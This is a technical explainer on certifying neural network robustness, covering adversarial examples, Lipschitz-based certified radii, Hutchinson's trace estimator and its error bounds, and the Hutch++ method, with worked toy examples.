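# Hutchinson's trace estimator and spectral bounds in certifying neural network robustness

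## What a robustness certificate needs to know about a network

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a computed distance from a given input within which no change to the input can alter the network's prediction. Computing one requires knowing how sharply the network's output can respond to changes in its input. For a network of useful size, the matrices that contain this information are too large to write down, so researchers measure them indirectly. Hutchinson's trace estimator, for instance, multiplies such a matrix by a few random vectors and uses the results to estimate the sum of its diagonal entries. Whether such a measurement can support a guarantee depends on whether it is an estimate or a proven bound, and on how much of the input space it covers.

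### Tests and certificates

An image classifier takes in pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a wrong answer. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the average change was 0.0065, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. Random noise did far less harm. Accuracy was still 51% on handwritten digits made barely legible by noise with a standard deviation of 1, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%.

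Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by εmn. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so if the weights have average magnitude 0.01, a shift of 0.007 per value changes the score by about 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. In the paper, a shift of 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the label the network GoogLeNet gave a photograph.

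Recent models still have this weakness. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), an attack reduced the accuracy of undefended CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to 0.0% on ImageNet photographs. Designers usually test defences by running known attacks, but a good result may only mean that the attack was poor. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, cut one defence's measured robustness from 58.61% to 29.52% of test images by designing an attack around the way it worked. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, explained that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest harmful change, whereas security requires a lower bound.

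A certificate supplies that lower bound. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define it as a radius, computed on the model itself, within which every input gets the same label. This guarantee covers attacks not yet invented, but it doesn't ensure that the label is correct, so a classifier that mislabels an image gives the same wrong label throughout the certified radius. A certificate is sound if it never overstates the radius.

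### Derivatives as matrices

F(x) is the vector of scores the network gives input x. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of the scores with respect to the input, with one row per score and one column per input coordinate. A small change δ in the input changes the scores by roughly Jδ. A Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a scalar function, such as the training loss or the difference between two scores. The input Hessian takes these derivatives with respect to the input and describes how the function's gradient changes as the input changes. The weight Hessian takes them with respect to the network's weights while the input stays fixed, so relating it to robustness against altered inputs requires a further argument.

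We can compute the remaining quantities for a toy classifier with two inputs and two scores, F₁ = 3x₁ and F₂ = 4x₁ + 5x₂. Its Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) at every input.

The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, here 3 + 5 = 8, and it equals the sum of the eigenvalues. By itself, it is a poor measure of sensitivity. A matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, −5) makes every vector five times as long, but its trace is zero. A classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 scores has a non-square Jacobian, which has no trace. The trace of JᵀJ is the useful one, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. In the toy case, JᵀJ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), so its trace is 50. This equals the sum of the squared entries of J, 9 + 0 + 16 + 25, and its square root, about 7.07, is the Frobenius norm of J.

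The spectral norm of J is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. J sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is √45 ≈ 6.71 times as long, and (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is √5 ≈ 2.24 times as long. These two factors are the singular values of J, the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, and the larger is the spectral norm. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm (45 + 5 = 50), so the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. The squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, 50/45 ≈ 1.11, is the stable rank. A value near 1 means that one direction dominates. A matrix with 1,000 equal singular values has a stable rank of 1,000, and its Frobenius norm overestimates its spectral norm by a factor of about 32.

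The same arithmetic explains why random noise is harmless. Averaged over all directions, the squared stretch equals the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of inputs. In the toy case, this average is 25, compared with a worst case of 45. With 150,528 inputs and a single dominant direction, a typical random change has about 1/388 of the effect of the worst change of the same length.

### Products without the matrix

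At four bytes an entry, the Jacobian of that 1,000-class classifier takes about 0.6 gigabytes for one image, and the input Hessian of one scalar takes about 91 gigabytes. The weight Hessian of a network with 25 million weights, small by current standards, has 625 trillion entries and would take 2.5 petabytes.

Multiplying such a matrix by one vector is far easier than storing it. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) gives the example of a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. If the vectors a and b each have a million entries, the matrix has a trillion, but its product with a vector v is the vector a multiplied by the number b·v, which takes two million multiplications to compute.

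Automatic differentiation, the software technique behind neural network training, can exploit a network's structure in a similar way. A network is a chain of simple steps. Forward mode carries a direction v through the chain alongside the input: each linear layer multiplies v by its weights, each activation function multiplies the result by its slope at the current value, and the final result is Jv. Reverse mode starts from a vector u of weights on the outputs and works backwards to Jᵀu, the gradient of the weighted sum u·F(x). Backpropagation is reverse mode applied to the loss. According to *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024), Jv takes at most 2.5 times as much computation as evaluating the function, and Jᵀu at most four times as much, whatever the size of J. Computing the whole matrix takes more work as J grows, because forward mode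 yields one column per pass and reverse mode one row.

To compute a Hessian H, which is the Jacobian of the gradient, the software differentiates twice. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) credits an efficient method for computing it to Pearlmutter (1994). Of the four ways to nest forward and reverse mode, Blondel and Roulet favour forward on top of reverse, which is about as fast as the best alternatives and needs somewhat less memory. Forward on forward needs a separate pass for every input. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), one Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as 12 function evaluations. Computing the full weight Hessian of the 25-million-weight network would take 25 million such products.

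It is therefore natural to measure computation by the number of matrix-vector products. In the toy case, one forward pass maps (1, 1) to (3, 9), and one reverse pass maps (3, 9) to (45, 45). Together they apply JᵀJ to (1, 1) without storing JᵀJ in memory.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

The Lipschitz constant L of the score function is the smallest number such that the scores at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. For a linear map, L equals the spectral norm. For a network, the straight line from x to x + δ can be divided into tiny steps. Each step changes the scores by at most the spectral norm of the local Jacobian times the length of the step, so the total change is at most the largest spectral norm along the line times the length of δ.

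Suppose class y has the highest score at x, and let the margin m be the gap between that score and the second highest. For the prediction to change, some rival j has to catch up, which means that the difference F_y − F_j has to fall to zero from a starting value of at least m. That difference is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in place y, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. The length of this vector is √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference can change by at most √2 times the change in the scores, hence by at most √2·L·‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ. The prediction cannot change as long as

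‖δ‖ < m / (√2·L).

Brau and colleagues and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also cover other ways of measuring distance, which alter the factor √2. For example, measuring both distances by the largest change in any single coordinate makes the factor 2.

In the toy classifier, the input (1, 1) has scores 3 and 9, a margin of 6. With L = √45, the certified radius is 6/(√2 × 6.71) ≈ 0.63. The difference between the scores is x₁ + 5x₂, whose gradient has length √26, so the true distance to the nearest change of label is 6/√26 ≈ 1.18. The certificate is sound, but its radius is just over half the true distance because it allows for a worst-case direction in the scores that this pair of classes does not have. Some certifiers reduce this gap by computing a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes, an approach that *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under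 Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes.

A large margin tells us little about robustness unless we also know L. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, which implies a Lipschitz constant of at least 103. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

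### Estimates and bounds

Because the formula divides by L, overestimating L only shrinks the certified radius, but underestimating it can make the certificate false. An engineer who knows only the toy Jacobian's Frobenius norm, √50, can use it as L. The radius drops from 0.63 to 0.6 and remains sound. But if a random method estimates the squared Frobenius norm as 10 instead of 50, the radius becomes 6/(√2 × √10) ≈ 1.34, which is false because the label changes at 1.18.

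An estimate used in a certificate may be right on average but too low on a given run, with no proven limit on the shortfall. Goodfellow made this objection, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," to CLEVER, a score that estimates a robustness radius from gradients sampled near an image.

A probabilistic bound has a limited chance of failure, measured over the method's own random draws, not over images or attacks. Randomized smoothing, which gives certificates of this kind, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote among the predictions. The certified radius grows with the winning class's lead. For noise of standard deviation 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10% for the top two classes, the radius is about 0.64. The certifier can only estimate these shares by sampling, so it has to allow for sampling error, and a smaller chance of failure requires more samples.

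A proved bound has no failure probability, but the proof assumes exact real numbers, and a computer rounds them. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler's team exploited flaws in a published certifier. The program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust to changes of length up to 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

### Points and regions

Automatic differentiation gives Jacobian-vector products at one input, but the certificate needs a bound on the Jacobian at every input an attacker could reach. For example, a classifier with one input and two classes might have a margin that stays at 1 up to x = 0.1, falls linearly to −1 at x = 0.12, and stays there. The margin's slope at x = 0 is zero, so putting that slope into the formula would imply that no change to the input can alter the prediction, but the prediction flips at x = 0.11.

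The margin's steepest slope anywhere has absolute value 100, which gives a sound radius of 1/100 = 0.01. A bound over a limited region can give a larger radius. The margin is constant between −0.1 and 0.1, so the whole interval is safe and the radius is 0.1. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) gives the general rule: a radius ε is safe if ε times the Lipschitz constant over the ball of radius ε is less than m/√2. The factor √2 drops out in this example because the constant describes the margin itself.

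Checking the slope at many points instead of one does not remove the problem. Goodfellow considered a staircase function with 255 steps per unit, placed in front of a network. The staircase only rounds the input to roughly the precision of an ordinary image file, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER assumes a finite Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with narrow ramps. If the ramps take up a millionth of each step, their slope is a million, and 1,000 random samples have a 99.9% chance of missing all of them. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw scores, which a saturated output layer cannot flatten, and that some of its many samples will probably fall outside a small flat patch around an image. This addresses flat patches with an edge within reach of the samples, but the staircase is flat around almost every sample. Narrowing its ramps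 raises the true Lipschitz constant while lowering the chance that any sample lands on one.

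## Hutchinson's estimator and how its error is bounded

### Smoothing splines and the influence matrix

Hutchinson's estimator comes from statistics, where it solved a problem in fitting smooth surfaces to noisy data. Suppose y is a list of n measurements, such as the rainfall at n weather stations. A smoothing spline is the surface that minimises the squared misfit to the data plus λ times a measure of roughness. If λ is too small, the surface fits the noise, and if λ is too large, it smooths out real features.

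The fitted values at the stations depend linearly on the data, so they equal Sy for some n × n matrix S, the influence matrix. With λ = 0 the surface passes through every measurement, S is the identity matrix I, and its trace is n. A smoother that replaces every measurement with the overall mean has 1/n in every entry of S, and its trace is 1. The trace therefore works as a count of the parameters that the fit effectively uses. In ordinary regression with p coefficients, as the lecture notes *Choosing the Smoothing Parameter* show, the corresponding trace is exactly p. Generalised cross-validation, a standard rule for choosing λ, picks the value that minimises

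n‖y − Sy‖² / (tr(I − S))².

The numerator takes one fit. The denominator requires the trace of a matrix that takes a great deal of computation to form when n is large. But for any vector z, Sz is the spline fitted to z as if z were data, so multiplying S by a vector takes one fit.

In the late 1980s Girard estimated the trace by fitting splines to random normal numbers. Hutchinson (1989), in *A Stochastic Estimator of the Trace of the Influence Matrix*, instead used random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gave a smaller variance. (Some citations give 1990 because the journal's index also lists the title under that year.) Epperly (2025), in *Make the Most of What You Have*, credits Tyler Chen with tracing related estimators back to quantum physics in the 1920s.

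### Why the average equals the trace

Let z be a random vector whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so that E[zzᵀ] = I. For a square matrix A,

zᵀAz = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ.

The expected value of zᵢzⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Only the diagonal entries survive, and E[zᵀAz] = tr(A). The estimator is the average of zᵀAz over m independent probes (m now counts probes, not the margin):

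H_m = (1/m) Σₖ zₖᵀAzₖ.

Each probe takes one matrix-vector product. The estimator is unbiased, so its expected value is tr(A) for every m. Multiplying A by the n coordinate vectors gives the diagonal, and therefore the trace, exactly, so random probes save work only if m is smaller than n.

The matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) has trace 5. For a sign probe z, zᵀAz = 2 + 3 + 2z₁z₂, which is 7 when the signs of z₁ and z₂ agree and 3 when they differ. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 5, although no single probe gives that value.

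### The Frobenius norm of a Jacobian

For a Jacobian J, the useful trace is that of JᵀJ, which equals the squared Frobenius norm. Since zᵀJᵀJz is the squared length of Jz,

E‖Jz‖² = tr(JᵀJ) = ‖J‖_F².

One forward pass of automatic differentiation gives Jz, and squaring its length gives an unbiased estimate of the squared Frobenius norm. In the toy classifier, whose Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) give squared lengths of 90 and 10, which average to the correct value of 50. A single probe would give 10 half the time, the underestimate that led to the false radius of 1.34 above.

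Reverse mode can also estimate ‖J‖_F². It computes Jᵀu for a random vector u with one entry per score, and E‖Jᵀu‖² = tr(JJᵀ) = ‖J‖_F². The training method *ROAD* (2026) uses this version with one set of sign probes for each image. In the toy case, u = (1, 1) gives 74 and u = (1, −1) gives 26. The average is again 50, but the values are closer together than forward mode's 90 and 10, so the direction of the pass can affect accuracy.

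For a symmetric matrix A, the single product Az gives both zᵀAz, which estimates the trace, and ‖Az‖², which estimates tr(A²) = ‖A‖_F². *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses both to estimate an effective rank, the squared trace divided by tr(A²). In the two-by-two example, A sends (1, 1) to (3, 4) and (1, −1) to (1, −2). The squared lengths are 25 and 5, and their average, 15, equals the sum of the squared entries of A.

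### Variance

For sign probes, zᵢ² is always 1, so the diagonal contributes exactly tr(A) and all the error comes from the rest of the matrix. If A is symmetric, each pair of positions i < j appears twice in the double sum, and the error is

zᵀAz − tr(A) = 2 Σ_{i<j} Aᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ.

The products zᵢzⱼ with i < j are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the estimate is therefore 4 times the sum of Aᵢⱼ² over i < j, which is twice the sum of all squared off-diagonal entries. In the example it is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, which matches the variance of the values 7 and 3.

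With Gaussian probes, the diagonal terms also contribute to the variance. The square of a standard normal variable has mean 1 and variance 2, so the diagonal adds 2 Σᵢ Aᵢᵢ² and the total variance is 2‖A‖_F². In the example this is 2 × 15 = 30, more than seven times the variance with random signs. Averaging over m independent probes divides either variance by m. If A is not symmetric, the formulas apply to (A + Aᵀ)/2, which gives the same value of zᵀAz for every z.

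Hutchinson's random signs give the lowest variance among probes with independent entries. Each diagonal entry contributes Aᵢᵢ² times the variance of zᵢ², which is zero only if zᵢ is always +1 or −1. Probes with dependent entries can sometimes do better. Epperly also considers vectors drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √n, for which the variance depends on how far the eigenvalues lie from their mean, not on how large they are. In the example, this variance is 2.5. Epperly concludes that signs and the sphere are both better than Gaussians. Signs suit matrices with large diagonal entries, and the sphere suits matrices with tightly clustered eigenvalues.

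Sign probes can have almost no advantage when n is large. In an n × n matrix of ones, the squared off-diagonal entries add up to n² − n, and the squared Frobenius norm is n². For matrices of the form JJᵀ, *ROAD* proves that the variance with P sign probes is at most (2/P)(1 − 1/n) times the squared trace, and the matrix of ones reaches this bound.

### From variance to a guarantee

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most the variance divided by ε². This bound is weak. Suppose A has a single nonzero eigenvalue and the relative error must be below 10% with at most a 1% chance of failure. With m Gaussian probes, the relative variance is 2/m, so guaranteeing this accuracy through Chebyshev's inequality requires 20,000 probes. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a million raises the requirement to 200 million.

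Cortinovis and Kressner (2020), in *On randomized trace estimates for indefinite matrices with an application to determinants*, proved a much better bound for Gaussian probes. A Gaussian vector has the same distribution in every orthonormal basis, so they work in the basis of A's eigenvectors. If A has eigenvalues λᵢ, the error of one probe is

Y = Σᵢ λᵢ(gᵢ² − 1),

where the gᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality says that the probability of Y ≥ ε is at most e^(−sε) times the expected value of e^(sY). That expected value is a product with one factor per eigenvalue, and for 0 ≤ t < 1/2 each factor satisfies

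log E[exp(t(g² − 1))] = −t − ½ log(1 − 2t) ≤ t²/(1 − 2t).

Adding up the terms with t = sλᵢ bounds the logarithm of the expected value by s²‖A‖_F² / (1 − 2s‖A‖₂), where ‖A‖₂ is the spectral norm. Setting s = ε/(2‖A‖_F² + 2ε‖A‖₂), and treating −Y in the same way, gives

P(|Y| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−ε² / (4‖A‖_F² + 4ε‖A‖₂)).

To cover m probes, Cortinovis and Kressner treat the average as one quadratic form in a single vector of length mn. Its matrix has m copies of A/m along the diagonal, so its squared Frobenius norm and its spectral norm are both m times smaller than those of A, and the exponent is m times larger. Setting the right-hand side equal to an allowed failure probability δ and solving for m gives the sample size. If

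m ≥ (4/ε²)(‖A‖_F² + ε‖A‖₂) log(2/δ),

then |H_m − tr(A)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The logarithm is the natural one.

The Frobenius term reflects ordinary fluctuations, which are approximately normal with variance 2‖A‖_F²/m. The spectral term covers rare large errors, which mostly happen when one gᵢ belonging to a large eigenvalue is unusually big. The failure probability enters the bound only through a logarithm, so making it much smaller takes few extra probes. Halving ε takes about four times as many probes, but only about twice as many with Hutch++, a later method that treats the largest eigenvalues separately.

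For sign probes, Cortinovis and Kressner proved a similar bound with 8 in place of 4 and with both norms taken after setting A's diagonal to zero. In the two-by-two example, with ε = 0.5 (10% of the trace) and δ = 0.01, the Gaussian bound requires 1,425 probes and the sign bound 424. Two matrix-vector products would give the trace of such a small matrix exactly. The bounds are useful for large matrices because the dimension n does not appear in them.

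### One large eigenvalue or a thousand equal ones

A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if it has no negative eigenvalues. JᵀJ always has this property, and for such matrices it makes sense to measure the error relative to the trace. Replace ε by ε·tr(A) in the bound and let μ = ‖A‖₂/tr(A), the share of the trace that belongs to the largest eigenvalue. Since ‖A‖_F² is at most ‖A‖₂·tr(A), a sufficient number of Gaussian probes is

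m ≥ (4/ε²)(1 + ε) μ log(2/δ).

For a 10% error and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 2,330 × μ probes. A matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue (μ = 1) therefore needs about 2,330 probes, while one with 1,000 equal nonzero eigenvalues (μ = 1/1,000) needs 3.

The difference comes from averaging within each probe. With one nonzero eigenvalue λ, a probe yields λg², the square of one normal number scaled by λ, with a relative standard deviation of √2, or 141%. With 1,000 equal eigenvalues, a probe yields the sum of 1,000 independent squares, and its relative standard deviation is √(2/1,000), or about 4.5%. Three such probes contain 3,000 independent squares, roughly as many as 2,330 probes of the first matrix. The bound is not very loose for the matrix with one nonzero eigenvalue, since a normal approximation to the average of m squares suggests that it needs about 1,330 probes.

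For A = JᵀJ, 1/μ is the stable rank of J, so the required number of probes is about 2,330 divided by the stable rank. This is a problem for bounding worst-case sensitivity, because the Frobenius norm is easiest to estimate when it is far above the spectral norm. For example, three probes are enough when the stable rank is 1,000, but the bound is then very loose. The two norms nearly agree only when one direction dominates, and estimating the Frobenius norm then takes thousands of probes. Other methods use random probes to bound the largest singular value directly. For a classifier with 1,000 scores, 1,000 reverse passes also give the whole Jacobian exactly, which takes less computation than 2,330 random probes.

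Only an underestimate of the trace can make a certificate false. For a positive semidefinite matrix, underestimates have a tighter bound because g² can be very large but never negative. Applying the same argument to −Y alone eliminates the spectral term, so the probability that H_m falls below (1 − ε)tr(A) is at most exp(−mε²/4), whatever the eigenvalues. With 1,843 Gaussian probes, H_m/0.9 is therefore an upper bound on the trace with probability at least 99%. If the estimate for the toy classifier were exactly 50, the bound on ‖J‖_F² would be 55.6 and the certified radius about 0.57, compared with 0.6 from the exact Frobenius norm. This would be a valid probabilistic certificate because the toy Jacobian is the same everywhere. For a real network, it would bound the Jacobian only at the input where the engineer ran the probes.

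Matrices with eigenvalues of both signs, which include most neural network Hessians, are harder. Their trace can be zero, which makes the relative error infinite for any nonzero error. Cortinovis and Kressner prove that for a diagonal matrix with n/2 entries equal to 1 and n/2 equal to −1, the Gaussian estimate from m probes is within ε of the true trace, zero, with probability at most ε√(m/(πn)). For n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, the probability of being within 1 of the true trace is below 0.6%. Sign probes are exact for that matrix because it is diagonal, but the same bound applies to them for the matrix with ones on the antidiagonal and zeros elsewhere.

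### Earlier bounds

For two decades, analyses of these estimators covered only the variance. In *Randomized Algorithms for Estimating the Trace* (2011), Avron and Toledo analysed how many probes a given accuracy requires. For positive semidefinite matrices of rank r, they proved that 6(log(2/δ) + log r)/ε² sign probes or 20 log(2/δ)/ε² Gaussian probes are enough. Since the Gaussian bound does not grow with the rank, they suggested that the probes with the smallest variance might not be the best in practice.

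The rank term was an artefact of the proof. Avron and Toledo had bounded the error along each of the r eigenvectors separately and added up the failure probabilities. Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher (2013), in *Improved bounds on sample size for implicit matrix trace estimators*, observed that H_m/tr(A) is a weighted average of one term per eigenvector, with weights λᵢ/tr(A). Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the exponentials, so a bound that holds for each eigenvector also holds for the weighted average. This reduced the required number of probes to 6 log(2/δ)/ε² for signs and 8 log(2/δ)/ε² for Gaussians, for positive semidefinite matrices of any size. The argument ignores the reduction in error from averaging across eigenvalues, so the sign bound still requires thousands of probes even when a few would be enough.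 For Gaussians, the paper also gives a bound multiplied by μ, which accounts for this reduction.

The table lists the number of probes, rounded up, that each bound requires for a 10% error and a 1% chance of failure.

| Bound | Probes | One nonzero eigenvalue | 1,000 equal nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avron and Toledo | signs | 3,179 | 7,324 |
| Avron and Toledo | Gaussian | 10,597 | 10,597 |
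| Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher | signs | 3,179 | 3,179 |
| Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher, with μ | Gaussian | 4,239 | 5 |
| Cortinovis and Kressner | signs | 4,663 | 5 |
| Cortinovis and Kressner | Gaussian | 2,332 | 3 |

The bounds for sign probes are sometimes larger than those for Gaussian probes, even though sign probes never give the estimator a higher variance. The constants reflect the limits of each proof, so they are a poor guide to choosing probes.

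*A Modern Analysis of Hutchinson's Trace Estimator* (Skorski, 2020) applied hypercontractive inequalities, which bound the high moments of a polynomial in random signs by its variance. The approach is elegant, but the resulting sample sizes are too small. The proof treats zᵢzⱼ and zⱼzᵢ as uncorrelated, although they are equal, and so omits a factor of 2 from the variance. Its main theorem implies that the relative variance of one sign probe is at most 1, but for a large matrix of ones it is nearly 2. A sign error in the final formula reduces the sample size further. For a 10% error and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 676 probes, but with that many the estimate for a large matrix of ones would be off by more than 10% about 7% of the time.

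In *Stochastic trace estimation for positive trace-class operators*, Bujanović, Grubišić and colleagues (2026) restate the Gaussian bound of Cortinovis and Kressner in its original form and extend it, with the same constants, to operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

### Norms that nobody knows

The general bound contains ‖A‖_F and ‖A‖₂, and someone who can only multiply A by vectors usually knows neither. Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher describe their own matrix-dependent bounds as "generally not computable for implicit matrices." For a positive semidefinite matrix, an engineer can assume the worst case, μ = 1, and use thousands of probes. For a matrix with eigenvalues of both signs, the engineer would first need a proved upper bound on its norms.

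Practitioners tend to use far fewer probes. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) uses 100 sign probes throughout and reports relative errors of up to about 5%. The sign bound that holds for every positive semidefinite matrix would require about 12,700 probes to guarantee 5% error with 99% probability. Using 100 can be adequate if the matrices have many eigenvalues of similar size or little weight off the diagonal, but the 5% observed for those matrices is not guaranteed for others.

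Estimating the missing quantities from the same probes does not guarantee a valid error bound. ‖Az‖² is an unbiased estimate of ‖A‖_F² that needs no extra matrix-vector products, but it can be too low. The standard deviation of the individual results can also understate the error. In the two-by-two example, two sign probes give the same value half the time, either 7 and 7 or 3 and 3, so the sample standard deviation is zero while the error is 2.

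### Reusing probes during optimisation

Every bound so far assumes that the matrix was fixed before the probes were drawn at random. That assumption fails when an optimiser adjusts θ to minimise the estimated trace of a matrix A(θ), using the same probes throughout. Let A(θ) have rows (2, θ) and (θ, 3), with θ anywhere between −1 and 1. The trace is 5 for every θ. With one sign probe the estimate is 5 + 2θz₁z₂, which is unbiased at each fixed θ, but the optimiser can always reduce it to 3 by setting θ to −1 or +1, depending on the probe. If all the off-diagonal entries of a symmetric n × n matrix can vary between −1 and 1, the optimiser can push a one-probe estimate n(n − 1) below the true trace. Training a network to have a small Jacobian norm on a fixed set of probes carries the same risk of underestimating the norm, which would make the network seem more robust than it is.

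Fixed probes are attractive all the same, because they turn a noisy objective into an ordinary function that any standard optimiser can handle. To justify their use, one needs a uniform bound, which limits the error at all values of θ at once. Saibaba and Ipsen (2025), in *Stochastic Trace Optimization of Parameter Dependent Matrices Based on Statistical Learning Theory*, proved such bounds for sign probes. Let θ̂ minimise the estimate and θ* minimise the true trace. The estimate at θ̂ is no larger than the estimate at θ*, so the true trace at θ̂ exceeds the true minimum by at most twice the largest estimation error over all θ. If there are N candidate values of θ, it is enough to hold each one's chance of failure to δ/N. The excess is then below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

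m ≥ (16/ε²)(2α_F² + εα₂) log(2N/δ),

where α_F and α₂ are the largest Frobenius and spectral norms that any of the matrices has after its diagonal is set to zero.

The number of probes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a finite search can be practical. One of Saibaba and Ipsen's applications is choosing where to place sensors. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 sites out of 100. With δ = 0.01, the logarithm rises from 5.3 for a single matrix to 35.8 for all of these placements, which multiplies the number of probes by about 7.

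For continuous parameters, the analysis covers the parameter space with a finite grid of points and uses a Lipschitz constant for A(θ) to bound how much A(θ) can change between them. When θ ranges over a ball in K dimensions, K times another logarithm replaces log N, so the number of probes that suffices grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The bound is therefore practical for a handful of parameters but useless for a network with 25 million weights.

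A simpler remedy is to draw fresh probes after the optimisation has stopped. The final matrix is then fixed before the draw, so the ordinary bound applies to it. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) takes the same precaution for a matrix that depends on a projection built during the computation. The algorithm builds the projection from a reference vector before it draws any probes, so the estimator remains unbiased. However, the engineer has to accept the fresh estimate, because redrawing until the trace looks small enough would again select favourable probes.

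## Hutch++ and XTrace: estimating the trace with fewer products

Hutchinson's estimator does worst when a few eigenvalues make up most of the trace. However, large eigenvalues are the easiest to find, since multiplying almost any vector by the matrix turns it towards their eigenvectors. *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2021) therefore computes the trace exactly along the directions the matrix stretches most and estimates only the rest.

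### Splitting the trace

Let m be the total number of matrix-vector products with an n × n matrix A. Hutch++ divides them into thirds:

1. Multiply A by m/3 random probes and compute an orthonormal basis for the results. The basis vectors are the columns of a matrix Q.
2. Multiply A by the columns of Q, which gives tr(QᵀAQ), the exact trace on the subspace they span.
3. Draw m/3 fresh probes, subtract from each the part that lies in the subspace, and apply Hutchinson's estimator to what is left.

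The sum is an unbiased estimate because

tr(A) = tr(QᵀAQ) + tr((I − QQᵀ)A(I − QQᵀ))

for any Q with orthonormal columns. A poor choice of Q raises the variance but adds no bias.

For the toy classifier, JᵀJ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), eigenvalues 45 and 5, and trace 50. Suppose the first probe is (2, 1), which is 18° away from the dominant direction (1, 1). Multiplying it by JᵀJ gives (70, 65), which is only 2° away. The part of the trace along (70, 65) is computed exactly as 44.95, leaving 5.05 to estimate. One sign probe then gives a total of either 44.96 or 55.04, whereas a sign probe applied to the whole matrix gives 90 or 10.

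If a Jacobian J has a single nonzero singular value, JᵀJ maps every probe onto the same line, so Hutch++ computes the exact trace with three products. Hutchinson's estimator needs thousands of probes for a 10% error. Hutch++ therefore helps most when the stable rank is near 1, which is also when the Frobenius norm is a tight bound on the spectral norm.

### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

Suppose A is positive semidefinite, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, and that Q captures the top k eigenvectors perfectly. The largest remaining eigenvalue, λₖ₊₁, is no larger than the average of the first k, so it is at most tr(A)/k. The squared Frobenius norm of the remainder is then

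λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + … ≤ λₖ₊₁(λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) ≤ tr(A)²/k.

With ℓ Gaussian probes, Hutchinson's estimator has a standard deviation of √(2/ℓ) times the matrix's Frobenius norm. For the remainder, this standard deviation is at most √(2/(kℓ))·tr(A). Since k and ℓ both grow in proportion to m, the error shrinks like 1/m, compared with 1/√m without the first two steps. A relative error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε products instead of 1/ε².

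Earlier researchers had already combined low-rank approximation with Hutchinson's estimator for matrices close to low rank. Random probes give only a rough approximation of the top eigenvectors, but Meyer and colleagues proved that one multiplication by A gives a good enough Q. They also proved that the worst-case number of products falls even when A is far from low rank. For a version with Gaussian probes in the first step and a slightly different split, they proved that the variance is at most 16·tr(A)²/(m − 2)².

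With 402 products, this bound gives a standard deviation of at most 1% of the trace, for which Hutchinson's estimator with Gaussian probes can need 20,000. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error is then below 10% with at least 99% probability for any positive semidefinite matrix. Chebyshev's inequality is again loose for much smaller failure probabilities. A failure probability of one in a million would take 40,002 products, more than the 6,384 that the Gaussian bound of Cortinovis and Kressner requires in the worst case. Meyer and colleagues also proved a bound of order √log(1/δ)/ε + log(1/δ), where δ is the failure probability, without specifying its constants.

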